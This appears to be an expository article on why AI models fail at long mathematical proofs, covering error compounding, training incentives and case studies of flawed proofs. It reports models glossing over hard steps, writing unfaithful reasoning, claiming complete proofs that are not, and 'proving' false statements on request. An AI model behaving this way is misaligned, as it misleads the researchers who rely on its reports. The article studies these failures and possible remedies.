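Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt at a move is correct, is 99%. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes at each move gives about a one in three chance of finishing without error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. Checks that take little compute can therefore keep errors from accumulating if they are made at every step, provided that the right answer is the most common one each time.

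This condition fails on some other tasks. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the method to a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half of the time. On those moves, voting makes the wrong move more likely to be selected, and later calls cannot undo it because each call sees only the current position.

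Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad move could lead to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini went from solving puzzles of 143 moves to solving puzzles of 195. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the votes agree on it. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that checking a move with an unrelated model is more useful than calling the same model again.

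### Measurements on newer models

In tests from 2026, models still succeed less often on longer tasks, though much depends on the model and the software around it. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has models operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, while no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. *VAKRA* (2026) gives models questions that require several linked look-ups, and every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its accuracy as the number of look-ups grew.

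*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests more recent models on writing code that builds 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (run in the Claude Code harness) each scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in its own harness, Codex CLI.

These results don't prove that small errors compound, because longer tasks may also contain harder parts. A guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) is a better test, since every round requires the same kind of yes-or-no judgement. Claude Opus 5 got between 3.3% and 20.8% of its judgements wrong, depending on the size of the game. With 16 abstracts to choose from, it made an error in five of eight games. Five other leading models made none in 40 games of that size.

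Repairing individual steps still helps strong models. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) used learned logical rules to find and replace faulty steps in chains of reasoning. This raised accuracy from 60% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 57% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A proof is a network

Puzzles and running totals are chains, in which every step depends on the one before, but a research proof usually branches. Suppose a paper proves lemmas A, B and C directly. Lemma D uses A and B, lemma E uses B and C, and the theorem follows from D and E. The paper also contains lemma F, which uses A, but no other result depends on F.

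If F is false, the theorem is unaffected, so F doesn't count towards n in the formula. If C is false, the proofs of E and the theorem fail, but the proof of D still holds. If B is false, the proofs of D, E and the theorem all fail. These results may still be true, but the paper no longer gives a reason to believe them.

A reader who checks only the proof of D will find nothing wrong, because D follows from A and B. The reader can find the mistake only by checking the proof of B, or by noticing that B has none. Similarly, anyone who accepts that n² + n + 41 is always prime can validly deduce that 1,681, which is 41², is prime. A false lemma can even make the rest of a proof easier, because it is often stronger than any true statement that could replace it. Dozens of correct pages after a lemma are therefore no evidence that the lemma is true.

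Lemmas can also fail together. If a model misreads a definition, it may get both A and C wrong, even though neither uses the other. A reader who checks one therefore learns something about the other, which the simple formula does not account for.

The network also determines how much work a repair takes. If the author replaces B with a weaker but true statement, D, E and the theorem need checking again, but A, C and F do not. The recheck can be limited in this way only if the proof states what each part depends on, which a phrase such as "by standard arguments" fails to do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that checks during generation are effective only where the links to earlier text allow each new piece to be tested locally.

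An error does more damage when other work reuses the result. A single sign error invalidated three OpenAI papers, and a false lemma in a library shared by several AI agents can affect every proof that uses it.

When a reader has limited time, which steps they check matters more than how many. Suppose a theorem needs 20 lemmas: five hard ones that each have a 6% chance of being wrong, and 15 routine ones that each have a 0.5% chance. The whole proof then has a 68% chance of being correct. Checking five routine lemmas and repairing any faults raises this to 70%, while checking and repairing the five hard ones raises it to 93%.

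## Why training favours a complete-looking proof over an admitted gap

Models tend to write least about the hard steps of a proof, which most need checking. Abouzaid and colleagues found that in June's First Proof solutions, the systems often worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. Students who are stuck in an exam sometimes do the same, because a blank page earns nothing. Developers score models in a similar way, during training and afterwards.

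### Rewarding the final answer

Companies train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Post-training* then adjusts its behaviour. For reasoning models, this stage relies heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

In training on mathematics problems with known answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem and puts the final answer of each in a marked box. A program compares each boxed answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. In one widely used method, the program then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. It adjusts the model so that solutions above the average become more likely and solutions below it less likely.

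Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and each receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Three reach the right answer by a valid argument, two reach it by guessing from a pattern, two give a wrong answer, and one admits that a case remains open. The average reward is 5/8. Relative to that average, the five solutions with the right answer each get +0.375 and the other three each get −0.625. Training therefore encourages the guesses as much as the valid arguments, and discourages the honest report as much as the wrong answers.

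*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The problem, from a North American undergraduate competition called the Putnam, is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its response contains no such examination.

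A real proof is short. If n = 2, then a, b and c must all be divisible by 3, and if n is 3 or more, they must all be even. Either way, dividing out the common factor gives a smaller solution of the same equation, and this cannot go on forever. Claude's solution contains none of this, but a program that checks only the final answer would give it full marks.

To find more such steps, Arcuschin and colleagues collected six models' correctly answered solutions to 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. They used a model to flag illogical steps that the text did not acknowledge, then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. When they generated new solutions to the problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions also contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. In a fresh conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the step about "careful examination" as obviously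 invalid, so a model can leave a fault unacknowledged in its written working even when it is able to recognise it.

The study compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. In all three pairs, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts despite having had more training with final-answer reward, so these results don't show that such reward causes shortcuts. Reasoning models may need shortcuts less often because they solve more of the problems. It is safer to conclude that final-answer reward doesn't eliminate shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues expect them to persist by default, because this kind of training doesn't reward valid intermediate steps. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

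### Proof scores in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, models were far better at producing answers than proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. People with experience of olympiads or national team selection graded the proofs. The best model averaged 30% (12.6 of 42 points) and most scored below 5%, although leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer.

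Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution. The graders also saw signs of final-answer training. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the conditions, but boxed only the number 2 as its answer.

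A year later, the best models had closed most of this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports a score of 98.2% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USA olympiad, after human review of the grades. For other models, answer scores were still a poor guide to proof scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final-answer contests (85.8% against 82.3%) but much worse on the olympiad proofs (74.4% against 95.2%). By October, GPT-6 Astra could prove seven of First Proof's ten research problems. Some models can therefore write rigorous proofs, but how a model behaves when it fails to find one is a separate question.

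### When a guess scores better than silence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. They show that generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text, so a pretrained model will make errors wherever it cannot tell the two apart. Such errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

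Most of mathematics is not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can derive a result it has not seen. But a model can't easily derive which paper contains a given lemma, or what conditions that paper places on it. These facts are much more like someone's birthday, which a model has to learn from its training data.

Post-training could teach a model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing then beats abstaining whenever p is above zero, so a developer who chooses the best-scoring version of a model will tend to choose one that guesses.

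The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best score by answering only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

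With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, since its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

With a threshold of t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. This gives the simplified version of First Proof's October scoring used above, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A model that is 60% sure is above the threshold, so it should now answer.

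For a proof, p is the chance that the whole argument is correct. Small risks compound across steps, so p can be as low as 60% even when no single step looks doubtful. At 60%, the model should submit the proof if the penalty for a wrong proof is 1 and withhold it if the penalty is 3.

Multiple-choice exams often use a milder penalty. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes, includes a rule that deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with N options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 25%. Blind guessing then earns nothing on average, but any answer more likely to be right than a blind guess is still worth submitting. A mathematician who plans to build on a lemma needs a much higher threshold.

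### Objections to the scoring argument

A penalty changes behaviour only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. In October, Humanize submitted ten wrong proofs despite the negative scoring. GPT-6 Astra also answered every problem, but it was right often enough to gain from doing so, and a well-calibrated system might have made the same choice. (A system is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the proofs it calls 80% certain are correct.) Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust their answers to a stated threshold. They also reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

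Test scores may not be the main cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the test-score argument beside two others, including a theoretical result that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. This is correct, but such a program would be useless for research, so the trade-off between usefulness and correctness remains.

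The other explanation is that companies train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The two explanations can both be true, since test scores and human ratings both favour a proof that looks finished, so changing the benchmarks alone might not be enough to get models to admit gaps.

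For mathematics, the most serious objection is that abstaining can throw away useful work. A document that proves four of five lemmas and marks the fifth as open doesn't fit the categories of right, wrong or abstention, and a specialist may be able to complete it. One of the solutions that passed in June settled only some cases of its problem. When Siege withheld five answers in October, the referees had no partial arguments on those problems to build on. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are incomplete, but defend them as an improvement on two. A better rule for research would let the model submit its work and separately score whether it describes the gaps correctly.

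### When the request assumes a proof exists

A request to "prove that X" implies that X is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests how often models accept this, using 504 plausible but false statements adapted from 2025 competition problems. One problem asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. A model wrote the alterations, and a former olympiad medallist refined them and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to spot.

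When given a false statement to prove, GPT-5 produced a "proof" 29% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. A panel of model calls classified the responses and agreed with human labels in 95% of a sample. Among the false statements adapted from proof problems, GPT-5 went along with 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. The risk was therefore higher on problems the model could not solve, which is where a researcher is most likely to want help.

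Models gave false proofs even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the conversation made it look as though they had proposed the false theorem themselves. This matters for harnesses that ask a model to invent lemmas and then prove them.

Telling a model to check the statement before proving it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 points. Much of the improvement came from responses that proved the original, true theorem without saying that the request was wrong. These responses contain no false proof, but they could still leave a hurried reader believing the false statement. Training a small model on examples of good behaviour lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. When two Qwen models each wrote 16 responses and rated their confidence in them, choosing by those ratings lowered the rate by 6.4% at best and sometimes raised it.

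*BrokenMath* stops at undergraduate level, but MathArena runs a similar test, called BrokenArXiv, on research mathematics. It alters claims from the abstracts of new papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports pass rates of 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4, 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

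GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on olympiad proofs but still tried to prove most of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. GPT-5.5 scored only three points higher on the olympiad proofs but passed BrokenArXiv almost twice as often. Skill at proving and willingness to admit failure can therefore improve at different rates. BrokenArXiv exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, because most statements mathematicians ask about are not deliberately false and the models had no access to the literature. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026.

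The wording of a prompt can add to the pressure. In June, First Proof instructed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return without a complete proof. Taken literally, this leaves a model that has failed with no acceptable response except to keep working. The round did not include a matching run without the instruction, so it is impossible to tell whether the wording contributed to the model's confident but flawed answer to Problem 5. A user who wants an honest report can at least say that a partial proof with its gaps marked is acceptable.

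### Rewarding valid proofs and honest self-assessment

Developers can also reward the steps of a solution instead of its final answer, using *process reward models* that label each step as correct or incorrect. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this method requires splitting a solution into steps, which is hard when the model writes freely. They instead trained small detectors to mark errors token by token, and even the smallest outperformed the much larger QwQ-32B. But their reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores mostly measure agreement with stronger models.

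In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that assesses whole proofs, and then used its scores as the reward for writing them. They began with 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts graded a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof got 0. The team then trained the verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score.

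Under this reward, the verifier could still earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After the team added this judgement to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

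Next came the model that writes the proofs. When asked to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-assessment).

The self-score's accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's own score and the verifier's. If the written self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the reward is as follows.

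| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Final-answer grading gives zero to both an admitted failure and a bluff with a wrong answer, whereas this scheme gives the admission 0.24. A correct proof still scores far higher, so the model has an incentive to keep looking for one and to repair any faults it finds before finishing.

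Suppose a proof is either fully correct, with probability p, or worthless. Under the rule, claiming that it is correct adds 0.24p to the expected reward, and admitting that it is flawed adds 0.24(1 − p). Claiming correctness therefore earns more than admitting a flaw only if p is above one half, the same threshold as in the scheme of +1, −1 and 0. But under this rule the model submits its proof either way, so a reader still gets the partial work.

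With large amounts of computation, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to expert graders. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. When it wrote 32 proofs of a problem and picked the one it rated highest, the verifier scored that proof well above the average of the 32.

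However, "typically" leaves the error rate unstated, and the comparison of self-scores relied on the same verifier that had supplied the reward. If the verifier overlooks a certain kind of gap, a proof that hides one earns full marks, much as a lucky answer does when only the final answer is graded. Human graders limited this risk at first, but an automatic procedure replaced them in the last two rounds of training. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and accepted a fault only if enough repeated checks confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

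The closest thing to a 2026 successor is a system that MathArena's researchers built by combining the software from *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a newer model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale. The official Putnam graders gave its proofs 86% on the 2025 competition, enough to place among the top three human contestants. DeepSeek's later general-purpose model, v4-Pro, may have retained some of the earlier training, but it scored only 14.2% on BrokenArXiv, where it tried to prove most of the false research statements.

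Calibration on research proofs is hard to measure because experts have to grade every proof. If a model labelled 25 proofs 80% certain and experts found 20 correct, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. A First Proof round has only ten problems, so it provides too few proofs from any one system to check that system's confidence labels.

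## Where the proofs break

The best record of what went wrong in the failed proofs is the comments of the mathematicians who read them, since scores show only how many failed. In February, the contributors of First Proof's ten questions each described the best AI attempts at their own question, and in June the referees reported on every solution. Four faults recur: a false or unproved claim presented as known, a real theorem used where its conditions fail, an answer to a different question, and local steps that the proof never shows to fit together. The models that made these mistakes predate GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October, so the examples are better evidence of how proofs fail than of how often the newest models' proofs fail.

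### A false premise followed by correct reasoning

Martin Hairer's February question is about probability measures, which assign a probability to every event. Two measures are *equivalent* if they agree on which events have probability zero. They are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other. In an endless series of coin tosses, the long-run share of heads is 50% with probability 1 if the coin is fair, but with probability 0 if it lands heads 51% of the time. The two coins therefore give mutually singular measures, although one toss is not enough to tell which coin was used.

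Hairer's measure, called Φ⁴₃, comes from quantum field theory and describes a random field in three dimensions. Adding the same nonzero smooth function to every possible field produces a measure that is not equivalent to the original, and the two are in fact mutually singular. Hairer and his co-author Jacopo Peroni prove this in much the same way as one would for the coins, using a quantity that tends to zero for the original field but grows without limit after the shift.

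In the tests that Abouzaid and colleagues ran in February, a model sometimes argued for the opposite answer, along these lines:

1. Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to the free field, a simpler measure for particles that do not interact.
2. Shifting the free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure.
3. Therefore Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to its own shifted version.

Step 2 is a classical theorem, and step 3 follows from the first two. But step 1 is true only in two dimensions. It is false in three, where the measures are mutually singular, a difference that goes back to an observation by James Glimm in 1968.

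In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) gave the same question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model. In one run it asserted step 1 without proof or reference, calling it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of its proof followed correctly from that step. The model may have learned the two-dimensional fact without its restriction, but we can't tell from the text alone.

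Almost all of the difficulty in June's Problem 3 was in the premise. Suppose independent voters each vote yes with probability p. Each vote has a fixed weight, and the weights add to 1, so the weighted share of yes votes is p on average. For which values of p is this share at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

With three equal weights and p = 0.34, the share reaches p only if at least two of the three vote yes. That happens about 27% of the time, so the inequality fails. Similar examples rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. For p ≤ 1/3, the contributors suspect that the inequality holds but could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their proof uses a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a problem about sums of real numbers that is almost 40 years old and only partly solved. They think proving the inequality for all p ≤ 1/3 may be about as hard as proving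 that conjecture.

UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both reduced the hard range to two lemmas that the cited papers do not contain. The first lemma compares the weighted votes with an ordinary unweighted average. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees found an explicit counterexample to the UCLA version. ChatGPT's version contains a strict inequality. Relaxing it to allow equality would give a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Apart from the lemmas, ChatGPT's argument is straightforward and appears correct, so in effect it cited a reference instead of solving the research problem. ProofCouncil passed because it claimed less, proving the inequality within the hard range only for special values such as p = 1/k and, for k of at least 6, p = 2/k.

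### A real theorem in the wrong setting

A proof can fail by applying a theorem where its conditions do not hold. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed its answer to Problem 5 was complete, but the answer contained this error. The problem was to decide whether a certain random equation has at most one *invariant measure*, a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT cited a result about where the process can go from a given starting point. The result holds for almost every starting point, but ChatGPT applied it to all of them.

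A process with two states, 0 and 1, that never moves shows why it matters whether a theorem covers every starting point or only almost every one. The measure that puts all its probability on state 0 is invariant. Under this measure, "almost every" start means all starts except a set of probability zero. State 1 is such a set, so a theorem about almost every start doesn't restrict what happens there. The measure that puts all its probability on state 1 is also invariant, so the invariant measure isn't unique. A theorem that every start leads to state 0 would rule out this second measure. In ChatGPT's solution, the pointwise version, which covers every start, was even labeled the "key point" of the argument. Most of the technical work in ProofCouncil's correct proof goes into an estimate from which a property of this kind follows.

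In one of Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake on Paul Nelson's February question, which comes from representation theory. The question is whether a single function W can make a certain integral nonzero across a whole family of cases, when a second function V may change from case to case. The correct answer is yes. The point of the question is the integral's twist, a shift in W's argument by an amount that depends on the case. A classical theory by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika covers the integral without the twist. Gemini used a formula from this theory as though the twist had no effect, and answered no.

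ChatGPT 5.2 Pro got much further in First Proof's own tests. It found a suitable W and reduced the question to showing that a simpler integral is not zero. It then tried to choose V so that the integrand had the same value wherever it was nonzero, because identical nonzero terms cannot cancel. Nelson pointed out that this is impossible even in the simplest case, where the integral is a *Gauss sum*. One example of a Gauss sum is

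e^(2πi/5) − e^(4πi/5) − e^(6πi/5) + e^(8πi/5) = √5.

The four terms are different complex numbers and partly cancel, but they still add up to about 2.24. So the integral is nonzero, as ChatGPT claimed, but not for the reason it gave. It had attributed the impossible V to a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Nelson found the error by looking for the first statement about V that isn't true in general.

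Several attempts at Shmuel Weinberger's topology question used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that for simple spaces comes from counting their pieces. Under this rule, if one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The rule is true for spaces with finitely many pieces, but the question also involves infinite ones. Weinberger described an infinite example in which both spaces have Euler characteristic 1, so the rule would require 1 = 2 × 1.

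The Howe-vector result that ChatGPT claimed is never true, but the other theorems misused here are real and could pass a citation check. The reader has to check whether each theorem's conditions hold in the proof. If they do not, the theorem's own proof may still be adaptable. Problem 2 was a variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem on the shortest paper strip that can form a Möbius band. The theorem assumes that the paper does not stretch, but the problem was about maps that change the lengths of edges. Momus applied the theorem directly and failed. The other three systems passed by reworking Schwartz's argument for the new maps.

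### An answer to a different question

In February, Lauren Williams asked for a *Markov chain*, a process that jumps at random between a set of states, whose long-run share of time in each state matches a certain formula. She ruled out chains whose jump probabilities are described using the polynomials in the formula. But the best solutions were chains of this kind, built with a standard recipe called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

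Suppose the chain's target is two thirds of the time in state A and one third in state B. From A, the chain moves to B with probability 1/2, which is B's target share divided by A's. From B, it always moves to A. In the long run, jumps from A to B make up 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of all steps, and jumps from B to A make up 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so the shares stay constant. The recipe works for any target, so it gives no information about Williams's formula. Some attempts replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent expression. Others replaced them with a simpler family of polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a chain.

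Changing the order of two phrases can also change a problem. Nelson asked for one W that works in every case, but some attempts constructed a different W for each case, which is an easier problem that already had a well-known solution. In some of these attempts, but not all, the model pointed out that it had solved a weaker problem.

Three June solutions argued for something other than what they needed to prove. On Problem 1, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. It also added an unnecessary condition and spent most of the solution verifying it. On Problem 10, it invented a definition of the central concept, so its strategy had nothing to do with the question. On Problem 4, UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

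Models can also take a question too literally. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* tested models on one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the conjectures left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. The prompts asked them to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but one proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample".

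Suppose, for example, that a paper contains the conjecture that every connected graph has an edge with some special property. A single vertex counts as a connected graph and has no edges, so it refutes the conjecture as written, but it doesn't refute the intended claim because the authors were obviously thinking of graphs that have edges. Some of the models' responses included a paragraph titled "Scope", which stated that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as written, and many of these also listed amendments that would exclude it. Such a response is useful because it shows the authors which condition they left out, but it is misleading to count it as the refutation of an open conjecture.

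The study used another instance of the same model to review each answer. In the first two attempts, about 60% of the counterexamples that passed this review were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would try them as a matter of course. The reviewing model judged that a significant share of them plausibly depended on imprecise wording. GPT-6 Astra Pro's six counterexamples were more substantial, and five required a non-obvious choice. No experts checked any of these answers, so the 125 proposed solutions cannot be counted as settled conjectures.

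### Local steps that do not fit together

Proofs in geometry often construct something near each point and then join the constructions, and the joining needs its own proof. A Möbius strip shows why. If someone divides the strip into short overlapping pieces and calls one side of each piece the top, each piece can agree with the next, but after one trip around, the top of the last piece meets the bottom of the first. The strip has no consistent top, even though no single choice was wrong.

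Mohammed Abouzaid's February question concerns a surface made of flat polygons in four-dimensional space, with exactly four faces meeting at every corner. The faces satisfy a geometric condition called *Lagrangian*, and the question is whether the surface can always be rounded off into a smooth one that still satisfies it. The two best AI solutions correctly showed how to smooth the surface near a corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human proof.

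Both proofs failed when they combined the corners with the edges. One used neighbourhoods of the edges that did not overlap those of the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. The other smoothed the corners first, which changed the surface's shape near the edges, so its method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

Abouzaid wrote that these errors could be repaired through long calculations with changes of coordinates, which would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation. He had designed his own proof to avoid most of that work. The AI solutions therefore had a workable strategy but were wrong as written, and they omitted the most laborious part.

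Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found it. The solutions moved every corner and edge into a standard position without discussing whether these moves were compatible. Two other contributors also had ways of rejecting a proof without finding the faulty line. Nikhil Srivastava asked about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's proof, which never used the fact that the roots are real, could not be right. Weinberger noticed that the AI proofs of his statement relied only on properties that also hold in known examples where the conclusion fails. A reader can apply the same test to any proof by checking where it uses each condition of the theorem. If a condition is never used, usually either the proof is wrong or the condition was unnecessary, though a proof that uses every condition can still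 be wrong.

### Why the hardest step gets the least detail

The referees observed that models wrote out routine steps meticulously and passed over the hardest one. This was also true of some correct proofs. UCLA's solution to Problem 9 passed, but it justified one step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". All four systems solved Problem 7, but each explained standard facts at unnecessary length and said too little about some of the less standard arguments. Uneven detail is therefore a reason to read the less detailed parts closely, but it isn't evidence of an error in itself.

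Problem 8, on matroids (an abstract form of linear independence), is typical of the failed proofs. A solution needed a construction and a proof that it always produced an object of the right kind. Before the test, the contributors gave a strong AI system a 60% to 70% chance of finding the construction and a 40% to 50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly. No system passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a readable solution that treated the easy material at length. At the crucial point, it gave only a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works. ProofCouncil claimed that the missing fact was already in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time checking this and concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

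Failed proofs mostly have their gaps at hard steps, partly because of how proofs are graded. A gap in a routine step is easy to fill, so a proof with one passes with minor revisions. The grading does not explain the confident wording that covers the gaps.

Limited ability also explains some of the failures. 王 reports that Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, analyzed the problems that the team's system did not solve. On some, the models never found a clever idea that the human proof depended on, and on others they had the right approach but could not complete all the details.

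Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide at university level in *QEDBENCH*. They had 48 experts grade proofs that five models from 2025 wrote for 272 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations, where proofs often follow a recipe, but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. But Gemini 3.0 Pro scored well in most subjects, so not all models have this weakness.

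Web access may also encourage models to quote a hard step instead of proving it. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert says mathematicians discussed their impression that proofs were more likely to be correct when the model could not search. Joe Kileel's best answer in February came from a run whose prompt discouraged searching. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* removed web search after its first round because some answers seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem. The evidence is thin, though, and some of it points the other way. In Weinberger's tests, the same false lemma appeared with and without the internet, and both of the best solutions to Abouzaid's question contained errors.

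None of this explains why a model would call a missing step standard instead of admitting that it is missing. Two solutions to Problem 5 allow a comparison, because GPT-5.5 Pro wrote both. In UCLA's harness, it listed conditions that would imply the result and acknowledged that it had not proved any of them. Under the prompt that demanded a complete proof, it covered the gap with a misquoted theorem. Two runs can't isolate the cause, but the first shows that a model can admit when it is unable to complete a step.

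The most plausible account combines these explanations. Gaps fall at the hardest step because the model cannot do it, and the wording hides them because training and prompts reward proofs that look complete. The wording probably comes from mathematical papers, where mathematicians often write "by a standard argument" when they expect experts to fill in the details. A model can learn where that phrase usually appears without being able to supply the argument.

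### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used First Proof's February comments to build a taxonomy with four categories. They then designed two tools to detect the first two categories. One looks up the works a proof cites, and the other searches for unsupported premises, which they call "premise smuggling".

| Category | Example | Found by citation check? | Found by premise check? |
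|---|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Lemmas missing from the paper cited for them | Yes | Partly |
| Premise smuggling | Hairer's question | No | Yes |
| Silent reformulation | Williams's question | No | No |
| Local-to-global gap | Abouzaid's question | No | No |

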